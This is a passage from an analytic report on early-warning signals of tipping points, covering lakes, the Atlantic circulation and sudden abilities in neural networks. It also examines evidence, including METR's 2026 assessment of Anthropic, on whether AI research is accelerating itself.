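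Carpenter and colleagues measured chlorophyll to track the algae, using daily samples and sensors that took a reading every five minutes. For several weeks in the summer of 2009, the recovery rate in the altered lake was close to zero and the correlation was close to 1. Variance was high for most of that year. The two lakes did not reach similar chlorophyll levels and numbers of small fish until mid-August 2010, so the warning came more than a year before the transition was complete.

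The warning signals appeared after the transition had begun, when bass were already breeding and the experimenters were still adding more. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they did not test whether anyone could still have reversed the change. They also do not know whether it involved a fold. They had designed the experiment to make detection as easy as possible, with slow change, frequent readings and a second lake. The University of Wisconsin–Madison notes in *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* that such intense monitoring may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

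### Tipping without slowing, and slowing without tipping

Slowing down can be a warning sign only when a system approaches a threshold gradually. *Understanding the critical rate of environmental change for ecosystems* (van der Bolt and van Nes, 2021) distinguishes two other ways a system can tip.

A shock is one way a system can tip without warning. At a residence time of 5 hours, the cubic reactor rests at 7% conversion and has an unstable fixed point at 20%. Adding enough product to pass 20% would ignite it, and no earlier reading could have shown this coming. A run of random disturbances in the same direction can also push it past 20%. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) concludes that purely random transitions may never be detectable in advance.

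A system can also tip because conditions change too fast. In van der Bolt and van Nes's model of cyanobacteria, the light rises from 100 to 800 units. If it rises by slightly less than about 50 units a day, the population grows quickly enough to shade itself and survives. At a slightly faster rate the population collapses, even though the final light level is the same and the system has not crossed a fold. The rise takes about 14 days, which would leave little time to collect readings.

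A system can also cross a fold without showing the usual signals. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) reports this in fairly simple ecological models with several variables. Recovery slows in only one combination of the variables, so an observer who measures a different combination may see no warning. Choosing the right combination requires detailed knowledge of the approaching threshold, which researchers often get only after the collapse.

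False alarms can arise even without noise problems or measurement errors. In the quadratic reactor, c is the difference between k and 1/τ, so it also falls to zero at the threshold, where the autocatalyst begins to build up gradually rather than jumping. A cubic reactor with an uncatalysed step at 4% of k has no jump, yet its recovery rate drops to 0.009 per hour at a residence time of 3.3 hours, lower than in the reactor 1% short of ignition.

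*Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies whole classes of systems that always show warning signals but have no critical transitions. In financial markets, *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* reports rising variability before all known crashes, but not the slowing that theory associates with a fold. Variability also rose strongly seven times without a crash following.

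### The prosecutor's fallacy

Much of the evidence outside the laboratory comes from past events. The review in Dakos's thesis, for example, cites a study that found rising correlation before each of eight ancient climate shifts, but the researchers had chosen those periods because a shift followed.

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed that studying only systems that collapsed can mislead. They simulated populations that die out if they fall below a certain size, and kept all conditions constant, so no population was approaching a fold. In 1,000 runs, 266 populations collapsed by chance. When they analysed only the readings before those collapses, variance and correlation had often risen, much more than in an unselected sample.

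This is because a population can collapse by chance only if it drifts a long way from its usual size, and a long drift in one direction raises both statistics. But at the time of the forecast, such a population would still have been more likely to recover than to collapse. The courtroom comparison comes from a 1968 case in California, in which a prosecutor argued that few innocent people would match a description. Even if that were true, it would not follow that a person who matches is probably guilty.

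In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), the same two researchers also measured error rates. They fitted a model of a stable system and a model of a system approaching a fold to each of three data sets. They then simulated 500 series from each model and checked how well different tests could tell the two kinds of series apart. The table gives the share of approaching transitions that each test caught when its false alarm rate was set to 5% of the stable series.

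| Data set | Number of readings | Caught by rising variance | Caught by comparing fitted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Antarctic ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

A test that catches 5% of transitions with 5% false alarms is no better than chance. Comparing fitted models worked better because it tests for the specific pattern of a fold instead of any increase. Both tests had an unrealistic advantage because the artificial series came from exactly the kind of system they assume.

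Wildlife managers have to use such tests without knowing whether a population will collapse. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* found no signal in either bird species, but this is not necessarily reassuring, because several simultaneous pressures on a population, or ordinary noise, could hide a signal.

### The Atlantic circulation

The best-known forecast of this kind today concerns the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. In some climate models, fresh water from melting ice and other sources can make it collapse. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, estimated that it would collapse around 2057 (95% range 2034 to 2128) if emissions continued as usual.

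Continuous measurements of the circulation began only in 2004, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used monthly sea-surface temperatures from part of the North Atlantic between 1870 and 2020, after subtracting twice the global average warming. In 50-year windows, variance and correlation rose above their normal range around 1970 and stayed there. To estimate a tipping date, they assumed that the circulation was approaching a fold at a constant speed and fitted the equation for a fold to the data.

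Their calculations also show that the period for a useful warning can be short. In their fitted model, the approach to the fold takes 110 years, and a 50-year window of data can reveal the rise in variance only in about the last 47. In roughly the last 16 years, random disturbances would tip the circulation in less than 50 years on average. Correlation is the weaker signal, because when variance requires 50 years of data, correlation requires about 75.

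*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a case study on climate change, reports that critics attribute such signals to red noise, disturbances that are themselves correlated over time. If the disturbances become more persistent, the readings do too, even if c has not changed.

Climate simulations can test warning signals because researchers can see when the simulated Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) collapses. *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2023) reports the first such tipping event in a state-of-the-art global climate model. The usual statistical signals depended on which stretch of data before the collapse was analysed. The paper instead proposes a physical measure, the amount of fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, and concludes from it that the real circulation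 is on its way to tipping.

*Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) analysed 50,000 simulated collapses, caused by a mixture of gradual change, fast change and noise. The standard signals had no predictive skill 200 years ahead. Runs that would collapse looked much like the others until shortly before they collapsed.

Other recent work supports the warning but not the date. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) found critical slowing down in the eastern part of the northern Atlantic in both observations and climate models, which agreed with a physical indicator of stability. The models matched the observed signal only if they warmed by more than the Paris Agreement's goal, which suggests that they make the circulation too stable.

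But Lohmann (2025), in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, points out that the circulation may weaken in steps, as deep water stops forming in one region after another. In Lohmann's model with two such regions, the trends in the early-warning signals depend on which quantity is measured, so it is hard to tell whether a partial or full collapse is coming, or when.

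A correct forecast of the fold would not give the date of the collapse either. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* describes work by Kim and colleagues, which found that the circulation could take up to 1,300 years to collapse after crossing the threshold. This is an extreme case of the delay in the reactor 1% past its fold. The assessment rates confidence in any timing as low.

The evidence that the circulation is losing stability therefore looks considerably stronger than the evidence for a tipping date of 2057. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen treat the close fit to their data as confirmation that the approach to tipping is steady, but the simulated nanoparticles showed that a good fit is weak evidence for a law.

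### Looking for slowing in AI progress

AI is a harder case than the Atlantic, partly because its capability probably has no resting state. Researchers could remove the rising trend and study the deviations from it, but these may not shrink over time, or may shrink very slowly.

For example, in the version above of Tadepalli's comparison of two growth rates where computing power grows by 2% a year and people do nearly all the research, a temporary increase in AI's share of the work fades at 3% a year, so it takes 23 years to halve. As growth in computing power rises to 5% a year, this recovery rate falls to zero, as the theory requires, but measuring the change would take many decades.

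Burtsev's model contains a similar effect. Without the delay, the recovery rate for one company's lead over an identical rival is

c = vh(1 − R)

so leads should last longer as R approaches 1. At the start of the scenario with a gain of 0.5, a lead would halve in about nine and a half years. With a gain of 3, where R starts at 0.75, it would take 33 years. But in that second scenario R passes 1 after less than three years, during which a lead would shrink by only a few percent. Real companies also differ in staff, funding and chips, which would swamp so small a change.

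Even if AI progress did have a suitable resting state, there would be too few readings. Suppose that c fell from 0.5 to 0.1 a month, a fivefold slowing, and that researchers took a reading every month. The correlation between successive readings would rise from 0.61 to 0.90. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen give the standard error of an estimated correlation as approximately

√((1 − ρ²)/n)

where n is the number of readings. With 20 readings before the change and 20 after it, the standard errors are 0.18 and 0.095. The difference of 0.30 is then only about one and a half times its own standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The variance would rise fivefold, but with 20 readings its standard error after the change would be as large as the estimate itself.

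Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen count a signal as detected when the change exceeds the sum of the two margins of error. At the 95% level, that would take about 45 monthly readings (nearly four years) before the slowing and as many after it. With quarterly readings, it would take about 28 (seven years) before and as many after. At its recent pace, METR's time horizon would double 23 times in seven years, so researchers could hardly treat c as constant for that long.

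Leading companies release their best models only a few times a year, at irregular intervals. Interpolating to fill the gaps would make the problem worse, because interpolated points are correlated with their neighbours by construction, as Boettiger and Hastings warn. The noise also varies over time. When METR changed its set of tasks, some estimates moved by more than half, and such a shift could be mistaken for a change in the fluctuations of AI progress.

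Companies could collect much more frequent data internally, such as the number of experiments their researchers finish each day. That would solve the shortage of readings, but the series would still need a stable level to return to. If a company kept hiring and buying chips, it would also be hard to separate the recovery rate from the effects of growth.

The method is more likely to work for AI adoption than for AI capability. In the model by Frigerio and colleagues, adoption stays at a low level until it reaches a fold. Employers could record daily how many people use AI in dozens of separate offices, giving replicates somewhat like the 46 yeast populations. The offices would have to be fairly independent, because a new model released to all of them on the same day would be a single shared shock.

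## Do sudden abilities in AI models give earlier signs?

AI as a whole has developed only once, but researchers can train a small neural network hundreds of times and watch abilities appear suddenly. Many of these jumps have earlier signs, either inside the network or in finer measurements of its answers. But in most cases, researchers learned what to measure by studying a jump that had already happened.

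### Grokking

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small networks to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97, arithmetic in which the numbers start again from 0 after 96. The network saw half of the table, with each number replaced by an arbitrary symbol.

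Within 1,000 steps the network answered nearly all of its training examples correctly. On the rest of the table, it barely improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to do equally well. Power and colleagues called this late generalisation "grokking".

The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. For one operation, when the network was trained on 25–30% of the table, each cut of one percentage point lengthened the median delay by 40–50%, so going from 30% to 25% would make it five to eight times as long. For another operation, the network memorised its examples but did not generalise within the allotted time, even when trained on 95% of the table. Accuracy scores alone would hardly distinguish such a network from one about to generalise.

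### Hidden progress

If a network were searching at random during the flat stretch, nothing could give a warning. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested whether networks search this way, using a puzzle called sparse parity. Each example is a string of ones and zeros, and the answer depends on whether a few particular positions contain an odd or even number of ones. The network must find which positions matter. With three relevant positions out of 50, there are 19,600 possibilities, and a partly correct choice predicts the answer no better than a coin toss.

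Barak and colleagues saw no early successes in a million training runs, whereas a random search would sometimes succeed almost at once. The error typically stayed flat for a long time and then fell quickly, while the weights moved gradually towards the solution.

They also analysed an idealised network that follows the same growth law as cubic autocatalysis before the raw material runs short. For three relevant positions, the inputs form three groups with one relevant input in each, and the network multiplies three weighted sums. Each relevant weight grows at a speed equal to the product of the other two. If all the weights start at 1, the relevant ones stay equal to each other, so

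dw/dt = w²

In suitable units of time, this gives w = 1/(1 − t). The irrelevant weights stay at 1 and add noise to the answer. With 10,000 inputs in each group, training would go as follows.

| Share of training time | Relevant weight | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 50.0% |
| 90% | 10 | 50.0% |
| 97% | 33 | 49.1% |
| 99% | 100 | 34% |
| 99.5% | 200 | 6.5% |

Halfway through, the network still does no better than chance, but its relevant weights have already doubled. Watching those weights would give plenty of notice, but knowing which ones to watch requires already knowing the solution to the puzzle. Barak and colleagues found a measure that does not require the solution, the largest change in any weight since the start. It rose during the flat stretch and could distinguish real learning from training on noise. They did not test whether it could predict when a run would succeed.

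Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a network that had learned addition modulo 113 computed its answers. The network turned each number into rotations around a circle, combined the rotations and read off the answer, using only five frequencies of rotation.

The researchers used this to build two progress measures, quantities that change gradually before performance jumps. Both use the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The restricted loss is the network's loss when its output contains only the five frequencies. The excluded loss is its loss on the training examples after the researchers remove those frequencies, and it rises as the network stops relying on memory.

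The network memorised its examples during the first 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 passes, its loss on new examples stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The loss on new examples dropped sharply only after pass 9,400. The hidden change therefore began about 15% of the way to that drop.

Nobody could have used these measures to forecast that run, because the five frequencies came from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also had no theory of how far the measures had to move before the jump. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers still typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training.

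### Jumps between smaller and larger models

Abilities can also appear suddenly when researchers compare models of increasing size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion weights and about 2 × 10²² training operations. Google's LaMDA needed about five times as much computation, so the threshold differed between the two families of models.

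When larger models show no improvement on a task, researchers can easily misread the reason. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the problem. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much computation as GPT-3, later beat chance without the changes they had proposed.

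Wei and colleagues also looked at the loss on six tasks where scores jumped suddenly. The loss was already improving in small models that scored close to chance. This showed some progress that was not visible in the scores, but Wei and colleagues could not use it to predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

### Pass-or-fail scoring

A score that gives no partial credit can make steady improvement look like a jump. Suppose a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability q. The probability of completing the task is then q²⁰.

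| Success per step | Success on the whole task | Chance of any success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 70% | 0.08% | 8% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 69% |
| 90% | 12% | More than 99.9% |
| 95% | 36% | More than 99.9% |
| 99% | 82% | More than 99.9% |

Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. Improving from 50% to 70% success per step is a large gain, but a test with 100 attempts would probably record no full successes at either rate. Improving from 90% to 99% per step raises full success from 12% to 82%. The test has a detection limit, like an instrument that can't measure the first traces of a chemical product.

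Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many emergent abilities look sudden because of how the answers are scored. They gave arithmetic problems to models of the GPT-3 family and scored the same answers in two ways. As model size increased, the share of completely correct answers jumped, while the number of wrong symbols fell smoothly. When they used many more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance.

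"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Two pass-or-fail scores, one for multiple-choice questions and one for exact matches, accounted for over 92% of the claims. On multiple-choice tasks where LaMDA's performance had seemed to jump, the jumps disappeared under a score that used the probability LaMDA gave to each answer.

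Forecasters can use this explanation to predict success on a task if they know how many steps it has and can measure each step separately. If success per step on a 20-step task has gone from 80% to 90%, errors have halved. Two more halvings would raise success per step to 95% and then 97.5%, and success on the whole task from 12% to 36% and then 60%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is only an approximation.

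Even when scoring creates the jump, the change can matter in practice. A user who needs all 20 steps to be correct gets far more from the model with 99% accuracy per step than from the one with 90%. Some jumps also remain with smoother scores. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) still found jumps on two multiple-choice tests when they measured the probability of the correct answer.

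### Prediction by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues wanted to predict a jump in ability using only models that had not yet made it. They used fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task. A model that performs at chance when given only a few examples in its instructions can succeed after fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned on more examples, the ability first appeared in weaker models.

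They measured this shift in OpenLLaMA models with 3 billion weights, using versions saved at different points in training. They then extended the trend back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the point where models would start to succeed without fine-tuning, and checked the prediction against models with 7 and 13 billion weights. The last column of the table converts the results into time, assuming that the computation used to train leading models quadruples every year.

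| Test | Training computation at the jump, compared with the best model used for the forecast | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 4.3 times | 13 months |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 3.9 times | 12 months |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times | 6 months |

These figures come from jumps that had already happened, so Snell and colleagues knew there was a jump to find. On GSM8K, one forecast narrowly failed, although forecasts from both earlier and later data succeeded. They also made a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming test that even the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion weights, almost always failed. They estimated that success would begin at about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger model of the same kind to test the estimate.

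Forecasting is much easier after an ability has begun to appear. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI managed to make predictions across a thousandfold increase in computation in such a case. Their method also requires examples of the task, so it can only forecast an ability that someone has already thought to test.

Later work found that even the general trends are often irregular. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved predictably on only 18 of them (39%) as the model's loss on general text fell. On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend or jumped.

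The pattern also depended on details of the experiment. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another. The studies shared some training text but differed in model design and in how they presented the questions. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), carefully chosen scores can reduce such irregularities but not eliminate them.

### Identical training with different results

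Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found jumps in ability that forecasters could not predict for a single model. They trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. For each network size, they trained hundreds of networks with the same settings but different random starting weights.

At many sizes, the networks split into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share in the successful group rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one network at each size could see either a sudden jump or a smooth trend, depending on luck. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so pass-or-fail scoring did not cause the split.

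There was also a real threshold, a minimum size below which no network succeeded, but most networks succeeded only well above it. The first success therefore gave some warning of what larger networks would do, though researchers would have needed many runs to see it.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in Qwen2.5, a language model with half a billion weights. They made 80 copies with random weights in the final layers and trained each on a mixture of news text and exam questions. With 5% exam questions, nearly all copies scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% all scored about as well as random guessing, or better. A version three times larger succeeded consistently at 10%.

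Even a perfect model of this trend would give only a probability for the next training run. Training a leading AI model many times would be far too expensive, so a company may see only one outcome.

### Warnings and false alarms

By 2026 researchers were testing many possible warning signs of grokking. One of the most studied is the overall size of the network's weights, but *ILDR* (2026) reports that this usually changes during or after the jump. The paper instead proposes measuring how clearly the network separates different classes of examples.

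*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports much longer notice from a measure of how the loss changes around the current weights. Of 13 training runs, 12 grokked, and in 11 of those the signal appeared before grokking. The notice lasted between 53% and 97% of the training time, depending on the size of the training steps. Only one run did not grok, so the experiment could not establish how often the signal would give a false alarm.

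The paper also fits a formula to the notice, in steps:

notice = 0.149 × T^1.18

where T is the number of steps until the network groks. The fit is very close, but for T above roughly 39,000 the notice is longer than T itself, which would place the warning before training began. The slowest runs took about 115,000 steps, so the formula already fails within the range of the data.

The most careful test so far is Howe's *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), which studies induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by finding what came next the first time. Earlier research had shown that before models gain this ability, they form a component that looks back at the previous word or part of a word. Howe used this component as the warning sign.

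In 30 small networks that differed only in their random starts, induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The warning came a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the total wait. Networks with earlier warnings almost always acquired the ability earlier. The training loss predicted this order equally well, but only 50 steps ahead. The first small improvements in the ability itself did not predict when it would appear.

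Howe then applied the forecasting rule to new networks without changing it. The ability appeared within the predicted 300-step window in all ten networks with a wider design, and in nine of ten networks that learned a different artificial language.

A harder test used a language in which looking at the previous word was useful for reasons other than induction. Howe trained ten networks that could not acquire induction, and the warning sign appeared in all ten. Neither the warning sign nor a small improvement in the ability was reliable on its own, but requiring both at the same time removed these false alarms.

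Changing the size of the training steps, or the number of examples used in each one, could also more than double the notice, so a rule based on 975 steps of notice would have failed. The fraction of the total wait that passed before the warning was much more stable, with a median of 84% across 80 networks. By that rule, a warning at step 10,000 would mean the ability should arrive around step 11,900. In five new networks trained with different settings, the ability always arrived within the range the rule predicted.

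Howe's grokking experiments were less successful. One signal seemed to give 34,200 steps' notice, but new runs showed that it mostly detected a change the experimenter had made to the training. In one group of tasks, networks that could never generalise showed more signs of progress than successful networks did before their jump, and no warning rule could keep false alarms to 5% or less.

The results for induction cover one ability in very small networks, and researchers had a warning sign only because they had already studied how that ability forms. Howe points out that most abilities of concern have no known precursor. Companies also lack comparison runs in which a large model cannot acquire the ability, so they can't measure the false alarm rate. Howe suggests creating such runs, for example by removing the training data the ability depends on.

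### One training run and many generations of models

The growth inside Barak and colleagues' idealised network is autocatalytic in form, but the feedback ends when training ends. A takeoff requires feedback from one model to its successors, and the finished network does not speed up the training of the next one. Hidden progress or a sudden jump within one model is therefore not evidence of that larger loop.

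Jumps on particular tasks could still make AI's contribution to research rise suddenly. If a research project takes 20 steps, a model whose success rate per step rises from 90% to 99% goes from completing about one in eight projects unaided to more than four in five. Company records of finished work might then look as if a takeoff had begun, although the underlying skill had improved steadily.

Success on that task would soon level off, reaching only 98% if the success rate per step rose from 99% to 99.9%. But the same improvement would raise success on a 200-step task from 13% to 82%. The next table shows the longest task a model can complete half the time at different error rates per step.

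| Errors per step | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7 steps |
| 1% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 693 steps |

If the error rate falls exponentially, the length of these tasks grows exponentially, even if AI contributes nothing to its own improvement. Success on each task still rises abruptly once the error rate is low enough for a task of that length. A constant rate of progress can therefore produce a long series of sudden new abilities.

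## Is AI research already speeding itself up?

Steady progress can produce a series of sudden new abilities, so these are weak evidence that AI research has sped up. A more direct test compares how fast a company's models improve now with how fast they improved when people did nearly all the research. METR made this comparison at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

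METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let the team use its models for free.

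On 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team stressed the uncertainty and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period.

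Outsiders can check only part of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure what to make of it, so even the full version might not settle the matter.

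METR's estimate is also narrower than the claims in some news coverage. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes Anthropic as developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks, and good scores on these can overstate how useful a model is. In a study included in METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that AI agents had written and that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark.

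### The index behind the estimate

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. A single benchmark cannot track progress for long, because weak models score close to zero on it and strong ones close to 100%. The index gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, and assumes that

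expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A statistical fit then finds the values that best match all the known scores. If some models have taken both an easy benchmark and a hard one, the fit can place both benchmarks on the same scale, so that even models that have never taken the same test can be compared.

If a benchmark has a steepness of 0.1 per point, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, one that is 10 points better scores 73%, and one that is 20 points better scores 88%. Each additional 10 points multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. The index is therefore logarithmic, like a chess rating, and if it rises in a straight line over time, the odds grow exponentially.

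METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In that year, Anthropic made roughly two years of progress at the earlier pace. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post that replots METR's data, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year.

The confidence interval does not cover every source of uncertainty. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analysis choices. It fell to 1.4 when the team included models from all developers. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

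Unreleased models also strengthen the case for acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that data from public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by the old rate of progress. Including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that reading much harder to defend. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well, which would still be an acceleration, though smaller than METR's main estimate.

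Faster growth in computing power could have produced the same acceleration. Companies had been increasing their training compute for years, but steady exponential growth in compute adds about the same number of index points each year, so it can explain a straight line but not one that gets steeper. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR had access to Anthropic's internal data on training compute and is confident that faster growth does not explain the acceleration. This argument applies to training compute, but sceptics have concentrated on the large amounts of compute that researchers use to test ideas.

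### How much feedback would be enough?

A doubled rate of progress does not show that the acceleration would continue if Anthropic stopped adding staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues addressed this in September 2026 by expressing their elasticity condition in index points. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

returns to research × increase in research effort per index point × index points gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency

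Increases in effort and efficiency are measured here on a logarithmic scale. Given the paper's estimates for the first and third quantities, raising the index by one point takes about 15% more research effort in the long run. Each point therefore has to make research at least 15% more productive (the second quantity) for the process to keep accelerating on its own.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used reports that AI had made engineers about four times as productive while the index rose by 16 points. With continuous compounding, that is

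ln(4)/16 = 8.7% per point

or about 9%, which is well below the threshold. However, this is an average over the whole period since the first coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. If the whole gain had come in the last 8 points, the figure would be ln(4)/8, or 17%, and the feedback would already be strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has in fact been rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

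All the inputs to this calculation predate METR's assessment. The fourfold figure matches what Anthropic reported for its staff in April, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. By November, the company's employees were informally reporting a twelvefold gain. At 29 points a year, the index would have risen by about 17 points in those seven months. If the gain tripled over 17 points, it grew by about 6.5% per point, less than before. The newer reports do not show a rising return, although the two figures may come from different people answering different questions.

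The 9% figure also assumes that the fourfold gain applies to research effort as a whole, but effort depends on computing power for experiments as well as on labour. If labour has a weight of 0.55, as Ryan Greenblatt has assumed in a similar model, making it four times as productive raises total effort only 2.1-fold, and the return falls to less than 5% per point.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain. It is inversely proportional to the returns to research, which Cunningham and colleagues calculate by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They cite estimates of efficiency growth from threefold to tenfold a year. Tenfold growth is about twice as fast as threefold on a logarithmic scale. Moving from the lowest estimate to the highest would therefore halve the threshold if nothing else changed, which is enough to reverse the conclusion.

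### Surveys, code and computing power

The 9% figure depends on people's estimates of their own productivity, which are not very reliable. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. The median reported increase in speed was threefold. The gap between value and speed is plausible, because a person can finish more tasks without finishing more of the important ones.

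Using one consistent question, the survey also asked about the past and the future.

| Date | Estimated value of work, compared with having no AI |
|---|---|
| March 2025 (recalled) | 1.3 times |
| March 2026 | 2 times |
| March 2027 (forecast) | 2.5 times |

The first figure relies on memory. METR gave several tentative reasons to doubt the size of the answers, including that its own staff gave lower ones. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may still be bad at judging their effect.

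In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) similarly judged that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample, its coarse questions and how they were framed.

The meaning of "four times as productive" is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a strict interpretation, in which AI helps as much as letting every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay calls a gain of that size very unlikely for the models of the time. Writing code four times as fast would matter far less.

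In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cautions that this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) nevertheless argues that it implies a substantial gain. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he finds that every standard economic model he tried puts the increase in a researcher's output at more than twofold. Some of his colleagues disagree. A simple case shows how this works. Suppose a researcher's output is

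(amount of code)^s × (amount of other work)^(1−s)

where s is the weight of coding. With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output doubles if s is one third and rises 2.8-fold if s is one half. If half of the new code is padding, so that the useful amount has risen only fourfold, the gain at s = 1/3 shrinks to 1.6. And even a doubling of each researcher's output would not double the company's progress if experiments were the bottleneck.

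OpenAI has reported a hundredfold rise in the share of its research computing power used to run coding models for its own staff. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. The increase shows how much more OpenAI's researchers rely on AI, but a company could use a hundred times as much computing power on coding agents and get only modestly better research.

Counting discoveries would measure output more directly. In August 2026, METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had made them more frequent. These records miss the algorithms that AI companies keep secret, which matter most for self-improvement. A simple count also weights minor and major discoveries equally. AI may help most with problems whose answers are easy to check.

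### From a doubled rate to superintelligence

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), published in early November, draws a much stronger conclusion from METR's assessment. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project and had not seen the redacted evidence. She argues that if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers far more than twofold.

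Cotra first separates software from training compute. Both contribute to progress, but training compute is not growing any faster, so software has to account for all of the acceleration. If software used to supply half of the progress, it must now be improving three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. If it supplied two thirds, it must be improving 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and about AI's share of it.

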